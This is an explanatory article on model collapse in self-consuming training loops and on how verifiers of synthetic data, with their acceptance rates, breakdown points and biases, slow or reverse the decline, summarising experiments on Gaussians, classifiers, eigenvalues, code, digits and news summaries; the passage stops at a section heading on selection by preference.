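# Human and automated verification as a safeguard when AI models train on their own output

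## Training on a model's own output, and what a verifier does

Generative AI models learn from large collections of text, images and other data, and a growing share of that data now comes from other models. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model, which is called the generator. In a self-consuming loop, each new model learns partly or wholly from the outputs of earlier ones. Under some conditions, the outputs lose quality or variety from round to round, a decline that researchers call model collapse. Checking the outputs before they enter the training data can slow the decline, stop it or even turn it into improvement, depending on how good the checking is.

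A developer trains a generator on real data, and the generator produces new data. A person or a program may then select among the outputs or correct them. A new model trains on the resulting data and becomes the next generator, and the cycle repeats. Most early studies left out the selection and correction step, so their results show the effects of training on unchecked output.

### Why an unchecked loop degrades

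In the simplest case, each data point is one number and the model is a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution) with variance 1. Each round draws n values from the current curve and uses their average as the mean of the next curve. Each average differs from the previous mean by a random amount whose expected square is 1/n, and nothing corrects the error because later rounds don't use the original values. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats the process as a random walk, in which the expected squared error after T rounds is T/n. With 100 values per round, the hundredth model's mean is typically off by about one standard deviation of the original curve.

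The spread of the curve behaves more strangely. Suppose that the mean is known and each round re-estimates the variance. Every round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, so one might expect the variance to stay where it is. Averaged over many runs, it does. But a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% leaves 75%, and in a typical run these losses add up to about 1/n per round. With 100 values per round the typical variance has lost over 60% after a hundred rounds, and in the long run it goes to zero. A few runs with enormous variances hold up the average. (If the mean is unknown too, and the modeller uses the common formula that divides by n, even the average variance shrinks, by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round.)

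Rare cases disappear first. When the variance has halved, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean appear half as often as they should, but values more than three standard deviations away appear less than a hundredth as often. If the data consists of separate categories rather than values on a curve, a rare category can disappear entirely. A category that makes up one item in a thousand has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of a thousand. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot come back.

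Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved a version of this for Gaussians in any number of dimensions and then tested for it in language models. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, in which it bears little resemblance to the original data and often has very little variance. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard set of Wikipedia text and used it to generate a dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. Fine-tuning on the real data had lowered it from 115 to 34. When they kept no real data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models.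 When they included a random 10% of the original data in each round, it rose only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This narrows the output even before the next model is trained on it, so part of the effect may come from the sampling method.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar loops with image models and varied the supply of real data. Models trained only on synthetic faces amplified a cross-hatched artefact within a few generations. Keeping the original photographs in every training set delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding enough new real images in every round did prevent it, and a modest amount of synthetic data then helped. The team also tried a setting that makes a generator favour its most typical outputs, which is roughly similar to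 selection. Image quality held up better, but variety fell faster. Any verifier that prefers typical outputs risks the same loss of variety.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

The worst of these results assume that each round's synthetic data replace all earlier data. In practice, the earlier data remain available after a model is trained. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which synthetic data are added to the original data.

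Their mathematical case is linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to labels that the previous model produced. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows linearly. Under accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set, and their noise adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6, about 1.64, however many rounds are run. If the training set grows at the same pace but holds only fresh synthetic data, the terms shrink as 1/i and their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. With purely synthetic data, the error stays bounded only if the dataset grows faster than that. In the Gaussian example of Xu and colleagues, doubling the sample every round caps the expected squared error at 2/n.

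The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in this test were also synthetic. At every model size, test error rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. For models that generate molecule shapes, accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds. For image models, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces no longer showed details such as glasses.

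Whether a slow rise of that kind counts as collapse depends on the definition. In one of the loops that Alemohammad and colleagues ran, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same figure as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Some concern error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit. Others concern the model's output: its variance goes to zero, rare cases vanish, distinct kinds of content vanish or blur together, or the output includes things with no counterpart in the real data. One concerns scaling laws, the regular relation between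 the amount of data and a model's performance.

In the same paper, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how long collapse would take. In the example with separate categories, the expected number of rounds until only one category survives is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. For web-scale text, that would mean trillions of models. They conclude that runaway error is unlikely as long as the training data still include real data, but they expect models to lose rare cases and cannot say how many or how fast. Some of these researchers also worked on the accumulation result, so the two papers are not fully independent.

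Real data matter because they carry information about the world that resampling can lose but not add. However, not every model needs real data in its own training set. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs. In its theory, a model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing, provided the data come from models that have stable sources themselves.

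### Synthetic data in current training

Developers now use synthetic data on a very large scale. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The larger ones trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens (word fragments), and the team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a mix of 20 trillion. Microsoft AI (2026), by contrast, built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" from other models by imitation.

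The K2 Team did not verify most of its synthetic pre-training data. It did not check the mathematical solutions against reference answers or run the generated code. The team argues that the model learns from each token in a document separately, so an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 spoils one small lesson and leaves those around it intact. The team worried more about sameness than about errors, so it varied its prompts and drew on retrieved web documents. It used verifiers later, in reinforcement learning, to reward the model for outcomes that pass a check.

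None of this is a closed loop like those that collapsed in the early experiments, because real documents still supply much of the content: about 6.5 trillion of the Trinity tokens are rephrased web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which every synthetic share from 10% to 90% beat a baseline of plain web text, with the best average score (16.8 against 13.8) on a plateau between 60% and 80%. The comparison covered only one round of training, so it cannot show the effect of repeating the process ten times.

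Synthetic text also gets into training data by accident, through the web. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified, though this figure is a projection and includes pages that AI only lightly edited.

Models are not getting worse by the usual measures of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures and finds that progress has accelerated on three and continued at a steady rate on the fourth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on data from the evaluation group METR, estimates that the length of task that models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.5 months. These gains come from more computing power and better training methods as well as from data, so they do not prove that synthetic data are harmless. They also do not measure variety, so models could slowly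 lose rare cases while their scores rise. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, calls the evidence on variety "mixed" and mentions a recognisable house style on which recent models converge.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier is a person, program or model that decides which outputs enter the training data. The word covers a crowd worker who rates summaries, a test suite that runs generated code, and a second language model that acts as a judge. Two rates describe how well a verifier separates right from wrong:

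- The true-acceptance rate, φ, is the share of correct outputs that it lets through.
- The false-acceptance rate, ψ, is the share of wrong outputs that it lets through.

An oracle is a verifier that is always right, with φ = 1 and ψ = 0. Oracles appear in theory and in controlled experiments where the researchers already know the answers.

Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 answers and 30% are wrong, so its error rate p is 0.3. A verifier with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2 accepts 630 of the 700 correct answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers in the training data falls from 30% to 60/690, or about 9%. In general it is

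pψ / (pψ + (1 − p)φ).

The verifier affects the purity of the filtered data only through the ratio ψ/φ. At a given ratio, a strict verifier that rejects half of the good answers costs more money, since the generator has to write more of them, but it does not increase the share of wrong answers in the data that remain. If φ and ψ are equal, the verifier is no better than random selection, and the filtered data have the same share of wrong answers as the raw data. For any given ratio, training on filtered data fails when the generator's error rate exceeds a threshold called the breakdown point.

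A verifier can do more than accept or reject outputs. It can rank several candidates for the same task so that only the best enters the training data. This always yields something to train on, even when every candidate is poor. A verifier can also correct outputs before they enter the training data. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) studies correction by a person or by a program that encodes expert knowledge.

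A verifier's yes or no can improve a model that has only its own outputs to learn from, because the verifier has information that the generator lacks. Take the Gaussian again, with a true mean of 0, and suppose that the model has drifted to a mean of 1. A verifier who rejects every value beyond 2 in either direction throws out about 16% of the samples, nearly all of them on the high side, and the next model's mean comes out near 0.72. The rejections move the model towards the true mean even though the verifier never states it. However, they also keep out of the training data the 5% or so of genuine values that lie beyond 2 in either direction. This verifier has a φ of 95%, but the genuine values it excludes are all rare ones.

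Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on only 500 real handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degraded badly and lost variety without a verifier, but with one they grew sharper, until they looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Their theory limits these gains, because over many rounds the model converges to whatever the verifier treats as the truth, including its errors.

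Yi and colleagues chose yes-or-no verdicts partly for practical reasons: they take fewer resources to collect and are less noisy than asking a verifier for the right answer, which it may not know. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, while confirming that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. Much generated code is also easier to check than to write, since a test can run it. But properly checking a plausible paragraph of medieval history may take nearly as much work as writing it.

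## How accurate a verifier must be in one round of training

A verifier that makes many mistakes can still protect a model. In the simplest case, it only has to leave more correct answers than wrong ones in the training data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Beyond Model Collapse* for models that sort items into two classes, and derived a formula for the breakdown point. Their theorem covers a single round, in which a generator labels some data, a verifier filters the labels, and a new model trains on what remains.

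### The breakdown point

Take a generator that labels real emails as spam or not spam and gets a share p of the labels wrong. With a verifier whose true- and false-acceptance rates are φ and ψ, a share (1 − p)φ of all the labels is correct and accepted, and a share pψ is wrong and accepted. Correct labels form the majority of the training data when

(1 − p)φ > pψ.

Adding pφ to both sides gives φ > p(φ + ψ), so the generator's error rate has to stay below

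p* = φ / (φ + ψ) = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Without a verifier, every label is kept, so φ and ψ are both 1 and p* is 0.5. The generator must then be right more often than it is wrong. With an oracle, ψ is 0 and p* is 1, so the generator only has to be right some of the time.

Suppose that a generator produces 1,000 labels, of which 400 are correct and 600 are wrong. A model that trains on all of them fails. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 45% of the wrong ones accepts 360 correct labels and 270 wrong ones. Its breakdown point is 1/(1 + 0.45/0.9), or about 0.67. The generator's error rate of 0.6 is below that, so training succeeds even though 43% of the accepted labels are wrong. If the error rate rises to 0.7, the same verifier accepts 270 correct labels and 315 wrong ones, and training fails.

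This is a poor verifier, since it lets nearly half of the mistakes through. Some working filters do much better. *VisionFoundry* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes synthetic images to train models in visual perception. It reports an audit of 140 outputs in which the pipeline's filter accepted 99 of 109 correct outputs and 1 of 31 wrong ones. That puts p* at about 0.97, against a generator error rate of 22%. Because the audit included only 31 wrong outputs, the true false-acceptance rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, but p* would still be about 0.84.

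The breakdown point, like the purity of the filtered data, depends only on the ratio of the two rates, not on their difference (Youden's index). A verifier that accepts 20% of correct labels and 2% of wrong ones therefore has a higher breakdown point (0.91) than one that accepts 90% of correct labels and 45% of wrong ones.

### Why accuracy jumps from 100% to 0%

Under the theorem, the new model's accuracy is 100% if p is below p* and 0% if p is above it, with nothing in between. (Here 100% means agreement with the best possible classifier, which may itself get some items wrong because the classes overlap.)

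The jump comes from having unlimited data. The two classes are like clouds of points on opposite sides of zero, and a linear classifier must find the direction from one centre to the other. Each correct label pulls it towards that direction, and each wrong label pulls it equally hard the opposite way, so the net pull is proportional to (1 − p)φ − pψ. With few examples, random scatter can outweigh a weak pull. With unlimited examples, the scatter averages out and only the sign of the net pull matters. The classifier therefore finds the right direction if 50.1% of the accepted labels are correct, but if only 49.9% are, it finds the exact opposite and labels every genuine email spam and every spam email genuine.

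Real datasets are finite, which makes the jump less abrupt. El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, found the same breakdown point when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of features. In their analysis, accuracy falls gradually as the generator gets worse and drops below chance, 50%, at p*. A generator just below the breakdown point produces a model barely better than guessing, so a developer needs some margin.

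They also extended the theory to mixtures of real and synthetic data. In the unfiltered example above, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by 200, so 200 real examples would cancel the surplus and any more would put correct labels in the majority. However, their generator produces the inputs as well as the labels, and distorted inputs lower accuracy even when every label is right, a problem that checking labels does not fix. In experiments on product reviews, handwritten digits and the safety training of a language model, models improved steadily as the share of synthetic data grew, provided the verifier was accurate. With weak verification, performance dropped, and any benefit appeared only with very large amounts of synthetic data.

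The theorem makes other assumptions that real tasks often break. It assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the verifier is equally accurate on both. It also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently, which rules out ranking outputs and keeping the best tenth. Finally, it assumes that all the examples in a class are about equally similar to one another, so there are no difficult subgroups where errors could be concentrated. Yi and colleagues call this kind of assumption about errors idealised.

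In one version of the proof, Feng and colleagues treat the two classes as unrelated instead of opposite. Correct labels then have to outnumber wrong ones within each class. A verifier could meet this requirement on average across both classes and still leave one class with mostly wrong labels.

Feng and colleagues also simulated training on limited data. One verifier used a dividing line tilted 15 degrees from the true one. The model trained on about 10,000 examples that this verifier accepted did better than models trained on more. The extra data probably reduced random error only slightly while making the model copy the verifier's tilt more closely.

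### Predicting eigenvalues

Feng and colleagues next tested the formula on a task with an exact answer. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix. Standard software can compute eigenvalues, so an oracle takes almost no effort to build. A prediction counted as correct if its relative error was within 1%. After training on 200,000 examples, this generator got about 20% right.

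The generator then predicted eigenvalues for millions of new random matrices. The team filtered the predictions with an oracle and with weakened versions of it, which accepted every correct prediction and a fixed share of the wrong ones. For these verifiers φ is 1, so p* is 1/(1 + ψ). The team then trained new models from scratch on 1, 5 or 10 million accepted examples.

Without filtering, the new model did worse than the generator, which counts as collapse in this study. This happened even with 10 million training examples, 50 times as many as the generator had. With the oracle, accuracy nearly doubled. At a looser tolerance of 2%, Feng and colleagues report a rise from 67% to 95%. Between these extremes, accuracy rose with p*, and with 10 million examples the new models began to do better than the generator at a p* of about 0.65. A verifier at that level accepts all the correct predictions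 and about 54% of the wrong ones.

The generator was right 20% of the time, so its error rate was 80%. Feng and colleagues call the break-even point of 0.65 close to that error rate, as the theorem would require, but the gap is 15 percentage points. At break-even, about two thirds of the accepted predictions were still wrong, yet the new model matched the generator. The task therefore needed a less accurate verifier than the theorem requires. One likely reason is that a prediction that misses by 1.5% counts as wrong but is nearly as useful for training as an exact one, and two thirds of the generator's predictions fell within 2%. It is also much easier to overtake a generator that is right a fifth of the time than to reach perfect accuracy.

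The same experiment shows that the generator needed an outside check because its own confidence did not help it find its good answers. Beam search produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth, compared with 20.2% for the model's single default answer. But the candidate that the model rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

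The benefit of filtered data also depends on which model trains on them. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on a million of its own outputs, selected by rejection sampling, and its accuracy at the 2% tolerance fell from 66% to 61.8%. A new model trained from scratch on the same kind of data reached 72.1%. When the data were selected from 50 candidates per matrix, the generator rose to 74.1% and the new model to 84.0%, but a stronger model fell from 93% to 87.3%. Even the best of the 50 candidates was within tolerance for only about 90% of matrices, so these data were less accurate than the stronger model was before it trained on them.

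### Summarising news

Few tasks have an oracle as easy to use as software that computes eigenvalues. For their last experiment, Feng and colleagues chose news summarization, where answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. Their dataset had about 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries. They fine-tuned the generator, Meta's language model Llama-2 7B, on an eighth of the dataset and then used it to summarize all the articles. They scored its summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human one.

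Three verifiers ranked the generated summaries and kept the top 12.5%, 25% or 50%. The oracle ranked them by ROUGE-1 score. The other two, Llama-3 (a newer model) and the generator itself, each kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, meaning those to which it assigned the highest probability.

Models trained on randomly selected summaries performed worse than the generator when the amount of data was the same, and nearly as well when there was more. Models trained on the oracle's selections always outperformed the generator. Training on the oracle's top eighth even produced a better model than training on the full set of human summaries, though a developer with a human summary for every article would have little need for synthetic ones. Training on Llama-2's selections from its own summaries also produced a better model than the generator. Llama-3's selections worked about as well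 as random ones.

This is surprising, since Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 and had trained on the human summaries of these same articles. The selection method explains much of the result. A low perplexity under Llama-3 means that a summary resembles what Llama-3 would have written, which may be a poor measure of which of Llama-2's summaries are best. Llama-2's own perplexity tends to be low on material that is easy for it, and Feng and colleagues suggest that such examples are easy to learn from. Llama-2 was also selecting from eight times as many articles as it had trained on, so self-selection changed which articles the new model trained on and brought in information from outside the generator.

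More generally, a better model can be a worse verifier if it shares more of the generator's mistakes. In the theory, φ and ψ depend on how accurate the generator and verifier are and how far their mistakes coincide. Suppose a generator mislabels 20% of emails, and a verifier accepts a label whenever it would have chosen the same one. A verifier that also mislabels 20% of emails, but independently of the generator, has a φ of 0.8 and a ψ of 0.2, which gives a p* of 0.8. If the verifier instead mislabels only 10% of emails, all of which the generator also mislabels, it accepts every correct label but also half of the wrong ones. Its p* is then only 0.67.

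The verifier most different from the generator isn't necessarily the best choice, because independence is only useful if the verifier's scores also track quality. As a verifier, Llama-3 differed more from the generator than the generator itself did, but it was still worse at selecting.

Llama-2's success with its own summaries came after a single round, but it may not last. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) proves that once a model approves everything it is likely to write, filtering by that model has no effect.

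### When stricter checking raises the error

Even a verifier that is never wrong can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied linear models that predict a number instead of a class. Their verifier is an oracle that accepts any answer within a tolerance δ of the truth. A smaller δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them, and sometimes a less varied set of questions. As δ shrinks, the new model's error can fall at first and then rise.

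The outcome depends on how random the generator's answers are. Suppose the true answer to a question is 100, the generator's best guess is 110, and the verifier accepts anything from 99 to 101. If the generator always gives its best guess, this question never enters the training data. The data then contains only questions the generator could already answer, so the new model learns little from it.

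If the generator instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10, about 5% of its answers fall in the accepted range. The accepted answers average about 100, so training on them corrects the original error. With a standard deviation of 100, fewer than 1% are accepted, and the generator has to produce about six times as many answers to get the same number accepted. The best amount of noise is in between. Sheen and Zhou compare the amount of noise to a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is.

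When the noise is large compared with the generator's typical error, a stricter verifier can be much more effective. If the new model updates all its parameters, the squared error that it inherits from the generator shrinks in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴, where δ is the verifier's tolerance and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the tolerance cuts this part of the error by a factor of 16 but only halves the number of accepted answers.

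The trouble comes with partial fine-tuning, in which developers update some parameters and freeze the rest to save effort. The frozen parameters keep their old errors. These act as extra noise in every accepted example, however strict the verifier is, and the noise averages out less well when there are fewer examples. One part of the new model's error therefore shrinks in proportion to δ while another grows in proportion to 1/δ. The two are in balance when δ is roughly

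√((d − s)/n),

where d is the number of parameters, s is the number that the developer updates, and n is the number of real examples that trained the original model. Beyond that point, stricter checking starts to do harm.

Sheen and Zhou also tried this on real data, predicting human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how similar two sentences are. They trained a linear model on 2,048 sentence pairs, used it to produce 32,000 noisy ratings for other pairs, and accepted those close enough to the human rating. An intermediate tolerance gave the lowest error, whether they updated all 762 parameters or half of them. But when they held the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a tight tolerance did best. In this test, a tight tolerance seems to have raised error mostly by leaving fewer examples to train on.

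An experiment on computer programs supports that reading. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write many solutions to programming problems and fine-tuned it on the ones they accepted. When they discarded three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem but kept the training set the same size by drawing on the rest, the model's success rate on new problems changed by only 0.03 percentage points, well within the noise. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones lowered the success rate by 1.58 points.

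False rejections therefore do little harm as long as the generator can supply another correct answer to the same question. In the same study, generating four times as many candidates per problem added 1.62 points when accepted solutions had to pass all the tests, but made no clear difference when the verifier accepted partly working solutions.

### From two classes to open-ended tasks

With two classes, there is only one way to be wrong, so all the wrong labels for an item agree with one another. Most questions have many possible wrong answers. If there are nine, and the generator's mistakes spread evenly across them, the correct answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. By the same counting argument, this requires (1 − p)φ > pψ/9. Even without a verifier, the generator could be wrong almost 90% of the time and still meet this condition. But if its mistakes concentrate on one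 wrong answer, correct answers need a majority again.

Programs can fail in many ways, and Zhou and colleagues found no sudden failure when half the programs were wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 1,300 of its own solutions, and varied the share that passed every test. When all of them passed, the model solved 7.39 percentage points more of the new problems than before. The gain was 3.59 points when half passed and 1.89 when a quarter passed, so it was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. The training data always included the original training solutions as well, which probably helped prevent a collapse.

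For essays, summaries and advice, there may be no clear line between right and wrong. Feng and colleagues extended their formula to such cases by giving each output a score between 0 and 1. An output with a score of 0.3 counts as 30% correct and 70% wrong, and p, φ and ψ become averages of these fractions. The condition p < p* then requires the accepted outputs to have an average score above 0.5. In the news experiment, the models' average scores were around 0.3. The summaries that Llama-2 selected from its own output are unlikely to have averaged 0.5, yet training on them improved the model.

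The p* threshold of one half should not carry over to open-ended tasks, and neither should the sudden jump in accuracy. Ranking verifiers by p* is more likely to carry over. In the news experiment, verifiers with a higher p* produced better models, even though the threshold itself meant little. A developer could therefore have people score a sample of outputs, calculate p* for several verifiers, and choose one before paying for training. The trade-off between generator and verifier should also carry over, so a generator that is wrong more often needs a verifier that accepts fewer of its mistakes.

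These measurements have to use outputs from the generator in question, and they can go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, describes a verifier that worked without reference answers. It rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of those to the hardest quarter, so a single value of φ would not have shown how weak it was on hard problems. As the generator became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. Even if it had accepted every correct answer, its p* would have dropped from 0.76 to 0.55. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, which offsets some of the verifier's decline, but its remaining mistakes are evidently harder to catch.

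## What the model converges to over many rounds

The breakdown point applies to a developer who filters the data once and trains once. With each further round, a small but steady bias in the verifier influences the model more, and the original real data influence it less. Yi and colleagues prove that the generator converges to whatever the verifier treats as the truth, and their proof also shows how fast this happens and when it does harm. Studies of people who pick the outputs they like best have found a similar convergence, along with a loss of variety.

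### The verifier's centre

The proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y, such as the price of a flat, from a list of features x by giving each feature a weight. Real data follow the true weights θ* plus random noise. The verifier has weights of its own, θ_c, which are the verifier's centre. It accepts a data point when

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The left side is the gap between the price in the data and the price the verifier predicts. On the right, r sets how lenient the verifier is, ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The developer sees only the verifier's yes or no for each point, not its weights.

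With a single number instead of a list of weights, the verifier's rule is an interval. The verifier in the earlier Gaussian example accepted values from −2 to 2 and pulled a model with a mean of 1 back to 0.72. Suppose the interval runs from −1.7 to 2.3 instead, so its midpoint, the verifier's centre, is 0.3. When the model's mean is below 0.3, the verifier cuts off more low values than high ones, which raises the average of the values that remain. When the mean is above 0.3, the verifier cuts off more high values and the average falls. The model's mean stops moving only at 0.3, where the two cuts balance, even if the true mean is 0.

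The model converges to the verifier's centre however strict the verifier is, but a stricter verifier gets it there in fewer rounds. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the centre by a factor below 1. Near the centre, this factor equals the share of the model's variance that remains after the verifier filters its values. If the verifier accepts values within two standard deviations of its centre, the factor is 0.77. At one standard deviation it is 0.29, and the model is almost at the centre after three rounds. At three standard deviations it is 0.97, and getting equally close takes about a hundred rounds.

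For the full regression model, Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + dσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j,

where ρ is the contraction factor, d is the number of weights, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the sum runs over the rounds j from 0 to k − 1, with n_j accepted examples for each weight. The first term is what remains of the starting distance. The second is random error from finite samples, in which older rounds count for less and less. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, both terms go to zero and the model arrives exactly at θ_c.

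Without a verifier, retraining does not pull the model towards the truth or any other value. On average, the next model's mean equals the current one's, so the contraction factor is exactly 1. Increasing the sample size can limit the random error, but a verifier's pull limits it even when the sample size stays the same. With a factor of 0.8 and 100 accepted values per round, the expected squared random error levels off at about 0.02. Without a verifier, the model's mean follows a random walk, and its expected squared error passes that level in the third round.

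Verification only works if the verifier catches errors in both directions. If it rejects values that are too high but never values that are too low, every round tends to lower the mean, and Yi and colleagues show that the model drifts downwards without limit. The drift keeps slowing, because the model soon produces few values high enough to reject. A reviewer who rejects long-winded answers but never curt ones might have a similar effect on a language model.

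### Early gains and later losses

A model can pass close to the truth on its way to a biased verifier's centre. Suppose that the truth is 0, the model starts at −0.2, the verifier's centre is 0.3, and each round multiplies the distance to the centre by 0.8. The distance starts at 0.5 and shrinks to 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. Ignoring random error, the model moves as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Long run |
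|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

After two rounds, the error is a tenth of its starting size. By round 8 it is larger than at the start, and in the long run it is one and a half times its starting size. A developer who tested the model after two rounds would have good reason to think the process was working and to continue.

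This model improved at first because it happened to start on the opposite side of the truth from the verifier's bias. From +0.2, it would have moved to 0.22 and then 0.24, with no early gain. A developer does not know which side the model is on, so Yi and colleagues average over the possible starting points when they analyse a single round. They find that the round reduces the variance from the original model but adds bias from the verifier. In this example, one round multiplies the original model's squared random error of 0.04 by 0.8², leaving about 0.026, and the verifier's bias adds (0.2 × 0.3)², or about 0.004. Using a finite number of synthetic examples also adds variance, but the developer can make that as small as desired by generating more.

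The average squared error therefore falls from 0.040 to 0.029 in the first round, and to 0.028 in the second. After that, the growing bias outweighs the shrinking variance and the error rises toward 0.090, passing 0.040 again by the fifth round. The result varies smoothly with the verifier's bias, without the sudden jump that Feng and colleagues found in classification.

Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases. With an unbiased verifier, the model keeps improving and converges to the truth. This takes more than one round, even with unlimited synthetic data, because each round closes only part of the gap (20% of it in this example). With a mildly biased verifier, the model improves at first, then plateaus or gets worse. With a strongly biased verifier, retraining makes the model worse.

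A verifier helps in the long run only if it is closer to the truth than the original generator was. For example, if the generator's typical error is 0.2 and the contraction factor is 0.8, a verifier with a bias below 0.2 improves the model in the long run. One with a bias between 0.2 and 0.6 helps in the first round but does harm later, and one with a bias above 0.6 does harm immediately.

The losses come from using the real data only once, to train the first model. After k rounds, the model is a weighted average of that first model and the verifier's centre, with the first model's weight equal to 0.8^k, or 11% after ten rounds and 1% after twenty. Both sources contain some information about the truth, so stopping early, with a mixture of the two, is better on average than running to convergence. Calculating the best stopping point requires knowing the verifier's bias. But if the developer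 sets aside some real data for testing, they should be able to see when the error on those data starts to rise.

All of this assumes that the verifier's centre stays where it is, which may not be true of human reviewers.

### Digits and news summaries

In simulated regressions, the model converged to the verifier's centre over 60 rounds, as the theorem predicts. It also converged there when Yi and colleagues chose the features at random or changed the shape of the acceptance region.

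Their test on handwritten digits follows the theory less closely. Each verifier was a small neural network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. The strongest had trained on all 60,000 real images, while the generator had trained on 500, so the verifier could supply a lot of information. In each round, the team kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most likely to be real. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.

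With the strongest verifier, FID improved quickly and then levelled off. The best model reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an earlier plateau or made the model worse. When the generator itself started from all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented the severe collapse that occurred without a verifier. This fits the theory, since the verifier then had no information beyond what was already in the generator's training data.

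A second measure, the negative ELBO, tracks how well the model accounts for real test images, and again lower is better. In runs of 50 rounds, it improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. The team increased the number of synthetic images by 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 per round. Larger increases sped up the early gains, but all three runs ended at nearly the same value, which suggests that the verifier, not the amount of data, determines the end point.

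FID kept improving while the ELBO got worse, so whether the later rounds helped depends on the measure. The verifier favoured images that looked real. It had no way to preserve variety, and it disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were hard to generate.

These results broadly match the theory but can't confirm its details. The verifier ranked images instead of applying a fixed standard, and nobody can write down the centre of an image verifier to check whether the model converged to it. Yi and colleagues suggest that the plateau may also occur because a generator that starts from 500 images has limited variety to work with, whatever the verifier does.

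They also extended the news experiment of Feng and colleagues to 15 rounds, using a smaller language model, SmolLM2-135M, and an oracle that kept the top 12.5% of summaries. With this filtering, scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without it, they fluctuated around the starting level and did not collapse, perhaps because the articles were real in every round. Since the verifier was an oracle, the experiment doesn't show how a biased verifier would affect the summaries.

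### Selection by preference

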